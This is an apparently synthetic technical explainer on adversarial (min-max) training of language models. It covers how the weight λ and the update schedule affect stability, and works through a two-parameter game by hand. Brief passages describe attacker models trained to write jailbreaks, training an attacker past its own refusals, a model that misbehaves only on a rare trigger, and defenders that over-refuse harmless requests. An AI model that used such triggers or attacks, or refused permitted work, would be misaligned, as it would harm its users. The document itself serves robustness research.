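# Weighting a language model's loss against an adversary's loss, and why min-max training becomes unstable

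## The two losses, the coefficient and the update schedule

Min-max training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust. The model trains on inputs chosen by a second process, which is trained to find inputs the model handles badly. With language models, the model being made robust is called the defender, and the second process, usually another language model, is called the attacker or adversary. The defender is trained to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are, and the attacker is trained to raise the same loss. Most of this work concerns chat models that should refuse harmful requests, but the method can also be used for other behavior.

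Suppose a model answers passengers' questions about a railway timetable. It gets nearly all the ordinary questions right, such as when the next train to the coast leaves. A second model earns a reward whenever it writes a question that the first answers wrongly. It soon finds that trains just after midnight cause errors, because most passengers think of the 00:10 on Sunday as a Saturday night train. The timetable model then trains on such questions and improves, so the questioner has to find other weaknesses. Whoever runs the training must set the difficulty coefficient, λ, which determines how much a wrong answer about the 00:10 counts relative to one about the 09:15, and the update schedule, which determines how long the questioner trains before the timetable model is updated.

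### Where the idea came from

The method began with the discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture make an image classifier misread it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits this discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others. Szegedy's group had already mixed these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, into training data, but finding each one took a lot of computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found them with less computation, generated new ones as the model changed, and cut one network's error rate on adversarial images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In the same year, *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is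 trained to tell them from real ones.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, took up adversarial training because they worried that a model might behave well throughout training and then do something unacceptable on some rare input. Paul Christiano proposed an adversary that searches for such inputs, so that training can penalise the model for what it does there. But some of these inputs are impossible to construct in advance. For example, nobody knows the factors of the very large number RSA-2048, so a model that misbehaved only on seeing them would pass any test its developers could write. Christiano's relaxed adversarial training therefore lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. In a later formal version, the penalty is the probability that a situation fitting the description comes up in use,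 multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably in it, so describing an unlikely situation adds little to the penalty. Attackers that write actual prompts do not reach the cases this relaxation was meant to cover.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a formula of a kind that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

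$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that supplies both. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and L is the loss. The adversary adds to the input a change δ from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. For each example, the adversary picks the permitted change that makes the loss largest, and training then adjusts θ to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. An average near zero would in effect guarantee that no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. In practice, under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

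Nobody can add a small δ to a sentence, so work on language models replaces the inner search with an attacker network that has parameters φ of its own and writes whole prompts. With the defender's ordinary work included, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)$$

L<sub>task</sub> is the average loss on ordinary inputs, L<sub>adv</sub> is the average loss on the attacker's prompts, and λ sets their relative weight. Using a trained attacker weakens the worst-case guarantee, because the attacker finds bad inputs but not necessarily the worst ones. A low L<sub>adv</sub> can therefore mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak.

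This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Training may not reach it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence proofs for GANs assume the players adjust their strategies directly. The proofs do not apply to real networks, where training adjusts parameters instead.

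### Two places for the coefficient

A coefficient in the defender's loss trades ordinary quality against robustness:

$$L_D(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)$$

In their 2014 paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the combined loss as α times the clean loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss. They set α to 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, and did not try other values because this first guess worked well enough. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains a chat model against an attacker model, instead uses α for the fraction of adversarial prompts in each of the defender's batches, with harmless prompts making up the rest. This fraction acts like a weight, so if a quarter of the batch is adversarial, λ is one third on average. A larger α therefore puts more weight on attacks, whereas in the 2014 paper it puts more weight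 on clean inputs.

The coefficient can also stand in the attacker's objective:

$$J_A(\phi)=\lambda\cdot\text{damage}(\theta,\phi)-\text{cost}(\phi)$$

The penalty applies to inputs that are unnatural or unfaithful, such as garbled text or a question no passenger would ask. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) uses an objective of this type, with adjustable coefficients for its terms. It rewards a drop in the classifier's confidence and penalizes slipping out of the original language, drifting from a reference model and losing variety within a batch. In this position, λ controls how odd an input may be if it does enough damage.

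### When the coefficient cancels

Suppose the two models have separate parameters and the attacker's objective consists only of damage. Multiplying that objective by a positive λ doesn't change the attacker's best strategy, because the most damaging prompt is still the most damaging when every score is ten times as large. It only scales the gradient, and with it the length of the attacker's next step. The same is true in the combined min-max formula, because L<sub>task</sub> does not contain φ. A single λ therefore shifts the defender's solution but only rescales the attacker's step.

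Even the rescaling mostly disappears. Adam, the widely used optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, divides a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, $\hat v$. If λ multiplies every gradient,

$$\frac{\lambda\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\lambda^{2}\,\hat v}}=\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

Kingma and Ba assume here that ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is zero. *Unit Scaling* (2023) adds that the scale must stay constant over all steps, and a schedule that raises λ halfway through a run breaks this condition. Under Adam's default settings, the average of the gradient adjusts to a change within tens of steps, while the average of the squares takes thousands. If λ jumps tenfold while the gradient is otherwise constant, the attacker's updates grow to about five times their usual size within twenty steps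 and take some two thousand steps to return to normal. This can matter in a two-player game because the players' relative speeds affect whether they converge at all.

A second term in the attacker's objective ends the cancellation. The usual one is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a reference model, which is typically the same model before this round of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence that it measures is the average, over texts that the current model writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier the current model makes them than the reference does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as expected reward minus β times this divergence, and give its exact solution:

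$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model π* takes the reference model's probability for a text y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward r; Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is λ times damage, only the ratio λ/β matters, so doubling λ has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the untrained questioner asks about trains after midnight one time in ten, and these questions always succeed while its other questions never do. The best attacker asks them 23% of the time at λ/β = 1, 45% at 2 and 86% at 4. Without the penalty, it asks nothing else for any positive λ. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety and preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

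The coefficient λ also matters when the two players share weights. When one network plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, each parameter receives the defender's gradient plus λ times the attacker's. Training settles where this sum is zero, and that point depends on λ. Adam cannot cancel λ because it rescales only the summed gradient. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for a mixture of data sources with very different numerical scales. Adam removed the overall inflation of the gradient, but the large-scale sources still converged first. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) rescaled losses in a network with shared layers and a separate output head for each task. It found that Adam was only partly invariant to the rescaling, and that the invariance appeared in the heads.

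### Preference optimisation, GRPO and success rates

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the solution above, trains on pairs of texts of which one, y<sub>w</sub>, is preferred to the other, y<sub>l</sub>. Let h(y) stand for the logarithm of how much likelier the model in training makes a text y than the reference model does. The loss is then

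$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text likelier and the other less likely, each measured against the reference. DPO needs no separate reward model. A pair records an order and no sizes, which bears on λ: if damage alone ranks the attacker's prompts, no positive λ can change a single label, but once the ranking subtracts a cost for unnatural text, a larger λ can reverse which prompt wins.

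Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, works with numerical rewards. For each prompt the model writes a group of G outputs, and each output receives an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of output i, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and s<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These advantages stay the same if the reward for a success is 10. If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage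 is zero and the reward gives the attacker no training signal.

GRPO thus cancels λ before the gradient reaches Adam, and it can do so even when there is a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that standard GRPO puts the KL term in the loss, outside the advantage. If λ scales the attacker's only reward, it cancels before the KL term, weighted by β, is added. β alone then sets the balance between damage and drift (*DeepSeekMath* used 0.04). Someone who wants a more aggressive attacker under this set-up has to lower β, since raising λ has no effect.

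Rewards with two parts are harder to weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a small bonus, weighted by λ, for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus could supply most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. Wang tried λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages showed no trend with λ, and every run collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less. According to Wang's derivation, λ matters only when the two parts of the reward vary by comparable amounts. The experiments involved no adversary and come from one independent researcher, but the derivation is one line long and applies equally to an attacker's reward. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a weight applied after normalisation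 sets the mix directly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its attacker this way.

Most of these systems report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the unwanted output, according to a judge. If the timetable model answers 30 of 200 questions wrongly, the ASR is 15%. The judge is often a model too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for example, uses a classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench. An ASR depends on both the attacker and the defender, so a fall during training is ambiguous until someone tests the defender against attacks from other sources.

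### Names for the coefficient

"Difficulty coefficient" is not a standard term. Papers use λ, α, β or w for the coefficient and call it a weight, a fraction or a trade-off parameter. "Difficulty" also has other uses. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) has a trade-off parameter that grows as problems get easier, but it controls pressure for short answers and involves no adversary. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines a difficulty score d(x) for training examples that is, confusingly, close to 0 for the hardest and 1 for the easiest.

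| Work | Symbol or name | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, on adversarial examples | α | Weight of the clean loss, with 1 − α for the adversarial loss |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | α, a fraction | Share of adversarial prompts in the defender's batch |
| *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* | α<sub>d</sub>, among other coefficients | Weight of variety in the attacker's loss |
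| *DeepSeekMath* | β, "KL coefficient" | Cost of drifting from the reference model |
| Wang | λ, "shaping coefficient" | Size of a bonus inside the reward |
| *The Overthinker's DIET* | α<sub>ada</sub>, "trade-off parameter" | Pressure for short answers |

### Who moves when

In a simultaneous update, the attacker and defender both compute their gradients from the current parameters and then step together. In an alternating update, one is frozen while the other takes one or more steps, and then they swap, so each computes its gradients against the other's updated parameters. The update ratio is the number of attacker steps per defender step.

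The GAN paper set the pattern of alternating k discriminator steps with one generator step. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would have taken too much computation and led to overfitting on finite data. The experiments used k = 1. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites later GANs with k = 5 and k = 2, and says a small k makes sense only if a small generator step barely changes the discriminator's best response.

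The extra steps go to the player in the inner problem, which is the discriminator in a GAN and the attacker in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* likewise runs two attacker training jobs before each defender job. In an attacker job, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 target behaviours, 1,536 in all, and trains on them in a single pass. Each job contains many optimiser steps, so two attacker jobs per defender job may not mean twice as many gradient steps, and ratios from different papers are hard to compare. *MAGIC* (2026) also alternates, freezing one player while the other trains, but it puts the defender in the inner problem and has the attacker anticipate the defender's reaction. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes both orders for GANs. The order can affect the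 result, because minimising a maximum does not always give the same answer as maximising a minimum.

### What tends to go wrong

Attacker collapse happens when the attacker stops producing attacks that help train the defender, because it refuses, repeats itself, outputs nonsense or gets no learning signal. *Generative Adversarial Nets* warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may map many different inputs to the same output. A safety-trained language model also tends to refuse to write attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker alone first, partly to get past these refusals, and *MAGIC* begins with supervised training on a pool of existing attacks.

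In over-refusal, the defender becomes safe by declining harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For example, a timetable model that sends every passenger to the ticket counter never gives a wrong departure time, and its ASR is zero. L<sub>adv</sub> does not penalise this, so the remedy has to come from the task side. *Learning to Attack and Defend* rewards the defender separately on harmless prompts, while *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* adds training pairs that favour the frozen defender's answer over a refusal.

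In hard-case overfitting, the defender fits the most extreme attacks and does worse on ordinary inputs or on attacks it has not seen. The timetable model might start to treat every departure as after midnight. The model's capacity seems to matter. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying clean examples does, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had to enlarge theirs from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to get their best result. A small defender trained with a large λ is therefore likely to lose ordinary accuracy as it gains robustness.

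## A two-parameter game solved by hand

When a training run with billions of parameters fails, it is hard to tell whether the coefficient, the step size or the update order caused the failure. A game in which each player has a single parameter contains all three, and a page of algebra settles how it behaves:

$$f(x,y)=\frac{a}{2}x^2+\lambda xy-\frac{a}{2}y^2$$

The defender chooses x to lower f, while the attacker chooses y to raise it. In the timetable example, x could describe how the model reads "00:10 on Sunday". A positive x leans towards the first minutes of Sunday, and a negative x towards the end of Sunday night. A positive y means that the questioner imitates passengers who mean the end of Sunday night, and a negative y means that it imitates passengers who mean the first minutes of Sunday. The model answers wrongly when x and y have the same sign, which is when λxy is positive.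 The terms with a are damping terms, which penalize each player for moving away from zero, much as a KL penalty discourages a model from drifting from its reference.

The equilibrium is x = y = 0 for every positive λ. The coefficient therefore cannot move the solution in this game, and can only affect whether training gets there. With step size η, a simultaneous update is

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_t-\eta\lambda\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,y_t+\eta\lambda\,x_t$$

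An alternating update differs in one symbol: the attacker's line has x<sub>t+1</sub> in place of x<sub>t</sub>.

### Without damping

Set a = 0 and λ = 1. Squaring the two lines of the simultaneous update and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1+η²). At η = 0.1 that factor is 1.005, so after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At η = 0.01, the same growth takes about 100,000 steps.

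The players spiral outwards because each responds to the other's previous position. The questioner shifts towards passengers whom the model misreads, the model overcorrects, and the questioner then shifts the other way. One lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began.

With alternating updates, the quantity x² − ηxy + y² has the same value after every round, so the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge to it. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, with η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

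*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results for this game, and Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that alternating players in zero-sum games of this kind stay bounded and cycle. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) treats players with many parameters, coupled by a matrix. Simultaneous updates diverge there at any constant step size, while alternating updates stay bounded up to a step size of 2 divided by the matrix's largest singular value, which measures the strongest coupling between the players. In the two-parameter game that value is λ, so the condition is ηλ ≤ 2. (At exactly 2 the players do drift outwards, by a fixed amount per round.)

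The game comes from research on GANs. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to one parameter per network. The real data are a single point at zero, the generator outputs a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with slope ψ. Near the equilibrium this is the undamped game, with λ replaced by the slope of the GAN's loss function at zero, which is one half for the original loss. Even when the generator's output matches the real data, nothing pushes ψ towards zero, and a nonzero ψ pushes the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues think that real GANs behave similarly because natural images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. Earlier work had proved that training converges near the equilibrium when the data and the generator's output both spread over the whole space.

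### With damping

Now set a = 1 and η = 0.1. For simultaneous updates, the same squaring gives a factor per step of

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2\lambda^2}=\sqrt{0.81+0.01\,\lambda^2}$$

The distance shrinks only if this is below 1, which requires λ² < 19, or λ below about 4.36. At λ = 4 the distance shrinks by 1.5% per step. At λ = 5 it grows by about 3% per step, and after 100 steps it is 18 times as large as at the start.

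For alternating updates, write c for 1 − ηa and s for ηλ. Substituting the first line into the second gives one round as a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}c&-s\\cs&c-s^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has determinant c² and trace 2c − s². Repeatedly multiplying by a two-by-two matrix shrinks every starting point to zero exactly when the determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of the trace is below 1 plus the determinant. Here the determinant is 0.81, which is below 1, and the trace condition becomes s² < (1 + c)², so s must be below 1.9 and λ below 19.

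Below this limit of about λ = 18.97, the convergence rate of alternating updates also doesn't depend on λ. Each round shrinks the orbit by 10% on average, so training converges as fast at λ = 5 as at λ = 1. Just past the limit, training abruptly starts to diverge, and at λ = 20 the distance grows by a factor of 1.73 per round.

For any ηa below 2, simultaneous updates converge when λ² < a(2/η − a), and alternating updates converge when λ < 2/η − a.

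| Step size η | Damping a | Limit on λ, simultaneous | Limit on λ, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | never converges | never converges (bounded below 20) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.36 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8.66 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.1 | 199 |

Whether λ = 5 is too large therefore depends on the step size, the damping and the update order. In this range, damping helps simultaneous updates a great deal but slightly lowers the limit for alternating ones. If a run becomes unstable after an increase in λ, a smaller step or a different update order may fix it, as may going back to the old λ.

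Some methods change the adversary's strength during training. *Improved Training with Curriculum GANs* (Sharma, Barratt and colleagues, 2018) used weights λ over a series of increasingly capable discriminators and shifted the weight towards the stronger ones as training went on. On a task of generating sine waves, the average distance to the nearest real wave was 1.13 with this curriculum and 1.51 without it. In the two-parameter game, a gradual increase doesn't help if λ ends above the limit, because nothing the players learn at a low λ protects them later. A real generator can keep what it learned from a weak discriminator, which is probably why a curriculum works there.

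### Long and short blocks

The update ratio and the length of each player's turn also change the limit. If both players take n steps per turn while the other stands still, with a = 1, alternating training converges when

$$\lambda<\frac{1+c^{\,n}}{1-c^{\,n}}$$

| Steps per turn, both players | Limit on λ at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 |
| to completion | 1 |

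A player that trains to completion moves to its best response, which is λ times as far from zero as its opponent. If λ exceeds 1, the opponent's best response is even further out, so the two players drive each other away from zero. Lengthening only the attacker's turn lowers the limit less. The limit is 8.6 with five attacker steps per defender step, and 4.36 again with an attacker trained to completion. For the undamped game, Mescheder and colleagues found that the limit depends on the product of the two turn lengths, so it falls with the square root of the update ratio.

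Researchers who train simulated robots and game-playing agents against adversaries report something similar for long turns. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent optimised for too long against a fixed adversary overfits to it, forgets how to handle earlier ones and starts to oscillate. They also warn that training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too fast. They write that, in practice, the adversary usually gets more updates per cycle than the agent.

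In their survey, Schott and colleagues describe very short blocks as data-efficient but less stable than longer ones, whereas in the game single alternating steps are the most stable schedule. Part of the difference is terminology: they call one-step turns "simultaneous", and note that many implementations compute both updates from the same batch of experience, which brings them close to simultaneous updates in the sense used here. The rest may come from noise. In the game, one exact gradient step always goes in a useful direction, while a reinforcement-learning adversary may need many episodes before it poses any threat. Language-model attackers learn from sampled text and probably have the same difficulty, so the game's result on single steps should not be applied to them without a test. The next section covers systems in which the effect of the ratio was measured.

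The survey's remedies for forgetting keep training the agent against old adversaries, so it has less opportunity to forget their attacks. In neural fictitious self-play, the adversary follows its newest strategy part of the time and an average of its past strategies otherwise. Other methods maintain a population of adversaries and sample from it. Schott and colleagues also describe a method that strengthens the attack when the agent does well and weakens it when the agent's performance drops, which amounts to adjusting λ based on the agent's results.

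### Separate learning rates

Instead of taking more steps, the attacker can take larger ones. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates and proved that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a point from which neither player gains by a small change. The slower player must change slowly enough for the faster one to keep up. If both learn at the same pace, training is guaranteed only to keep returning to a region around the solution, which can be very large.

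The two-parameter game with a = 1 confirms this. If the attacker keeps its step size of 0.1 and the defender's falls to 0.01, the limit on λ under simultaneous updates rises from 4.36 to 10.4, and any λ is stable if the defender's step size is small enough. Reducing both step sizes to 0.01 raises the limit further, to 14.1, but then the attacker learns slowly too.

The proof has three conditions that matter for language models. The ratio of the slower learning rate to the faster one must shrink toward zero during training, but real runs usually keep it roughly constant. The gradients must change smoothly, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU units. And for every fixed state of the slow player, the fast player must have a stable best response. The undamped game violates this last condition because, whenever x is not zero, the attacker can raise f without limit by changing y.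 This explains why Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help in their one-parameter GAN. Heusel and colleagues mention weight decay, a form of damping that penalizes large parameters, as a way to meet the condition.

In their experiments, separate learning rates improved image generation on four datasets and text generation on one, a more encouraging result than the list of conditions suggests. Choosing the rates took some care because the same rate disturbs the other player by a different amount depending on whether the generator or the discriminator uses it. In some cases, the generator can have the larger rate without disturbing the discriminator.

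### Penalties, averages and look-ahead steps

Several other stabilisers from GAN research act as damping in the undamped game. One is a gradient penalty on the discriminator, which penalises steep slopes. In the one-parameter GAN, this penalty is proportional to ψ² and plays the same role as the attacker's term −(a/2)y². Damping the attacker alone is enough to make simultaneous updates converge for λ below 3.16 when a = 1 and η = 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence with penalties that pull the slope towards zero, or with noise added to the images. They also showed that the popular WGAN-GP does not always converge when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per turn. Sharma and colleagues use a version of the WGAN-GP penalty that applies only to slopes above one, so it supplies no damping near the equilibrium, where the slope should be zero.

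*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (Munk, Harvey and Wood, 2020) puts the penalty on the other player, the generator. It adds the squared size of the discriminator's gradient to the generator's loss, which steers the generator towards places where the discriminator has little left to learn. In the undamped game the attacker's gradient is λx, so this adds wλ²x² to the defender's loss, where w is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 1 and η = 0.1, simultaneous updates converge for w between 0.05 and about 10. Munk and colleagues saw the same pattern in real GANs, where too small a weight changed little and too large a weight destabilised training. They set the weight automatically so that the penalty's gradient is never larger than the generator's original gradient. On small colour photographs, the method scored 14.5 with two discriminator updates per generator update, against 15.0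 for ordinary training with five (lower is better). Scores varied by about that much between random seeds, so the main gain is needing fewer updates.

Averaging, by contrast, leaves the training dynamics unchanged. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* shows that with alternating updates, the average of all iterates approaches the equilibrium, and its distance shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t rounds. After 1,000 rounds at η = 0.1, the players are still circling at distance 1, but their average position is within about 0.02 of zero. With simultaneous updates, the average diverges along with the iterates. Moving averages give old positions less and less weight and so keep circling. With a weight of 0.99 on the past, the circle in this game has a tenth of the original radius.

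In a look-ahead step, usually called an extragradient step, both players take a trial step, compute new gradients at the point they reach, and apply those gradients from their original position. In the undamped game, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 − η²λ² + η⁴λ⁴), which is below 1 whenever ηλ is. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, whereas plain simultaneous updates increase it by almost exactly the same factor. Each look-ahead step requires a second gradient computation, which adds considerable work when two large language models must generate text for each gradient.

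### The defender as leader

The look-ahead step treats the players alike, but a defender can also anticipate its opponent. In a Stackelberg game, named after an economist who studied competing firms, a leader moves first and takes into account how the follower will respond. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, applied the idea to language models, with the defender as leader. (MAGIC, described earlier, gives that role to the attacker.) The attacker adds a small change δ to the numerical vectors that represent the words, and takes K gradient steps to make the model's output differ as much as possible from its output on the clean sentence. The defender minimises its ordinary loss plus α times this difference. Its gradient has an extra term for the attacker's response:

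$$\frac{d\mathcal F}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\theta}+\alpha\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{leader}}+\underbrace{\alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}}_{\text{response of the follower}}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell_v$ is the difference between the two outputs, and $\mathcal F$ is the total. Ordinary adversarial training drops the last term and treats the attack as fixed.

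Suppose the attacker in the undamped game takes one step, from y to y + ηλx. If the defender treats the new value as fixed, its gradient is λy + ηλ²x. If it also differentiates through the attacker's step, the gradient of λx(y + ηλx) is λy + 2ηλ²x. The additional ηλ²x pulls x towards zero, so anticipating the attacker's step acts as damping. The circle becomes an inward spiral that shrinks about 150-fold in 1,000 rounds. The extra term would be zero if the attacker had already reached its best response, so a defender gains most from anticipating an attacker that is only partly trained.

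Zuo and colleagues aimed more to improve performance on clean text than to increase robustness. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, their method raised the average score of the small model BERT-base from 81.5 to 84.5, compared with 83.8 for the best conventional adversarial method they tested. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, it scored 32.8 on the BLEU scale, against 30.3 without any adversary and 31.6 for the best competing method. One or two attacker steps were enough. When they raised the permitted size of δ from 0.01 to 0.5, the conventional method got steadily worse, while theirs performed well over a wide range of sizes.

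These results are good, but the attacker is a small vector that restarts from random noise for every sentence. Earlier attempts to anticipate a whole discriminator network in GANs did not reliably help. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of parameters, which makes the gradients noisy. A language model used as the attacker is far larger than such a vector, and its prompts consist of discrete words, so the defender cannot directly differentiate through them.

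### What the game leaves out

The two-parameter game has the same curvature everywhere, so one calculation covers every starting point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and its curvature changes with the parameters. A λ that keeps training stable in one region may be too large in another, and the game may have many local equilibria, or none that training can reach.

The game also has exact gradients. If each player's gradient contains random noise of fixed size, the players hover around the equilibrium, and their average squared distance from it grows as λ approaches its limit. With simultaneous updates, η = 0.1 and a = 1, that squared distance is six times as large at λ = 4 as at λ = 1, so noisy training would look bad well before λ reaches its limit of 4.36.

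In this game, x and y can change by arbitrarily small amounts, while an attacker's prompt changes by whole words and a judge's verdict may jump from failure to success. The players also use plain gradient steps. Adam would mostly cancel the effect of λ in the undamped game, but not in the damped one.

### Controlling curvature along the attack

A recent proposal addresses the first of these gaps, varying curvature, for systems of interacting language-model agents. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, start from the worry that an adversary climbing a very uneven loss may overshoot or oscillate. The usual remedy limits the model's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to each input, in every direction at once, and this can cost ordinary performance. They penalise sensitivity only in the directions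 that the adversary takes:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(\pi_\theta(s+\delta))+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\lVert J_\theta(s+\delta_t)\,u_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

The state s is what the agent observes, π<sub>θ</sub> is its policy, and u<sub>t</sub> is the adversary's direction at step t. Here λ weights the smoothing, and a larger value makes the adversary's climb gentler. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that if the adversary's step size is at most 1/(L<sub>L</sub>γ² + C), its loss rises without oscillating, where L<sub>L</sub> bounds the curvature of the loss as a function of the agent's action, γ bounds the sensitivity along the path, and C bounds the curvature of the policy.

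The assumptions hold only in part for chat models. The standard training loss is a smooth function of the scores a model gives to possible next words, and in many architectures these scores vary smoothly with the input vectors, so the theory could apply to attacks on those vectors. It does not cover written prompts, and Mumcu and Yilmaz say that δ stands for a shock to a shared environment, such as a spike in demand, not adversarial text.

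The constant C is a bigger problem. The proof assumes some finite C exists, but the penalty does not reduce it, and nobody has measured it for a large language model. If L<sub>L</sub>γ² were 1 and C were 10, removing all sensitivity along the path would raise the permitted step size only from 0.091 to 0.1.

The claimed advantage over limiting sensitivity in all directions is also doubtful. It requires the adversary's directions to stay within a fixed part of the input space, so that the model can remain sensitive elsewhere. Yet Mumcu and Yilmaz note that adversarial directions often span many dimensions, which would leave few directions in which the model could remain sensitive. Their proof constructs a model that is very sensitive outside the protected part. But the adversary finds its direction by passing the loss gradient back through this model's Jacobian, so that direction would shift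 towards the sensitive ones unless the loss were flat there.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only the adversary's climb against a fixed defender. In the two-parameter game, that climb does not cause the divergence. With x fixed and a = 1, the attacker's steps converge for every λ as long as η is below 2, even at values of λ where joint training diverges. The paper reports no experiments, so it remains untested whether smoother attacks also stabilize training when both models are learning.

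## Three systems that varied the coefficient or the update ratio

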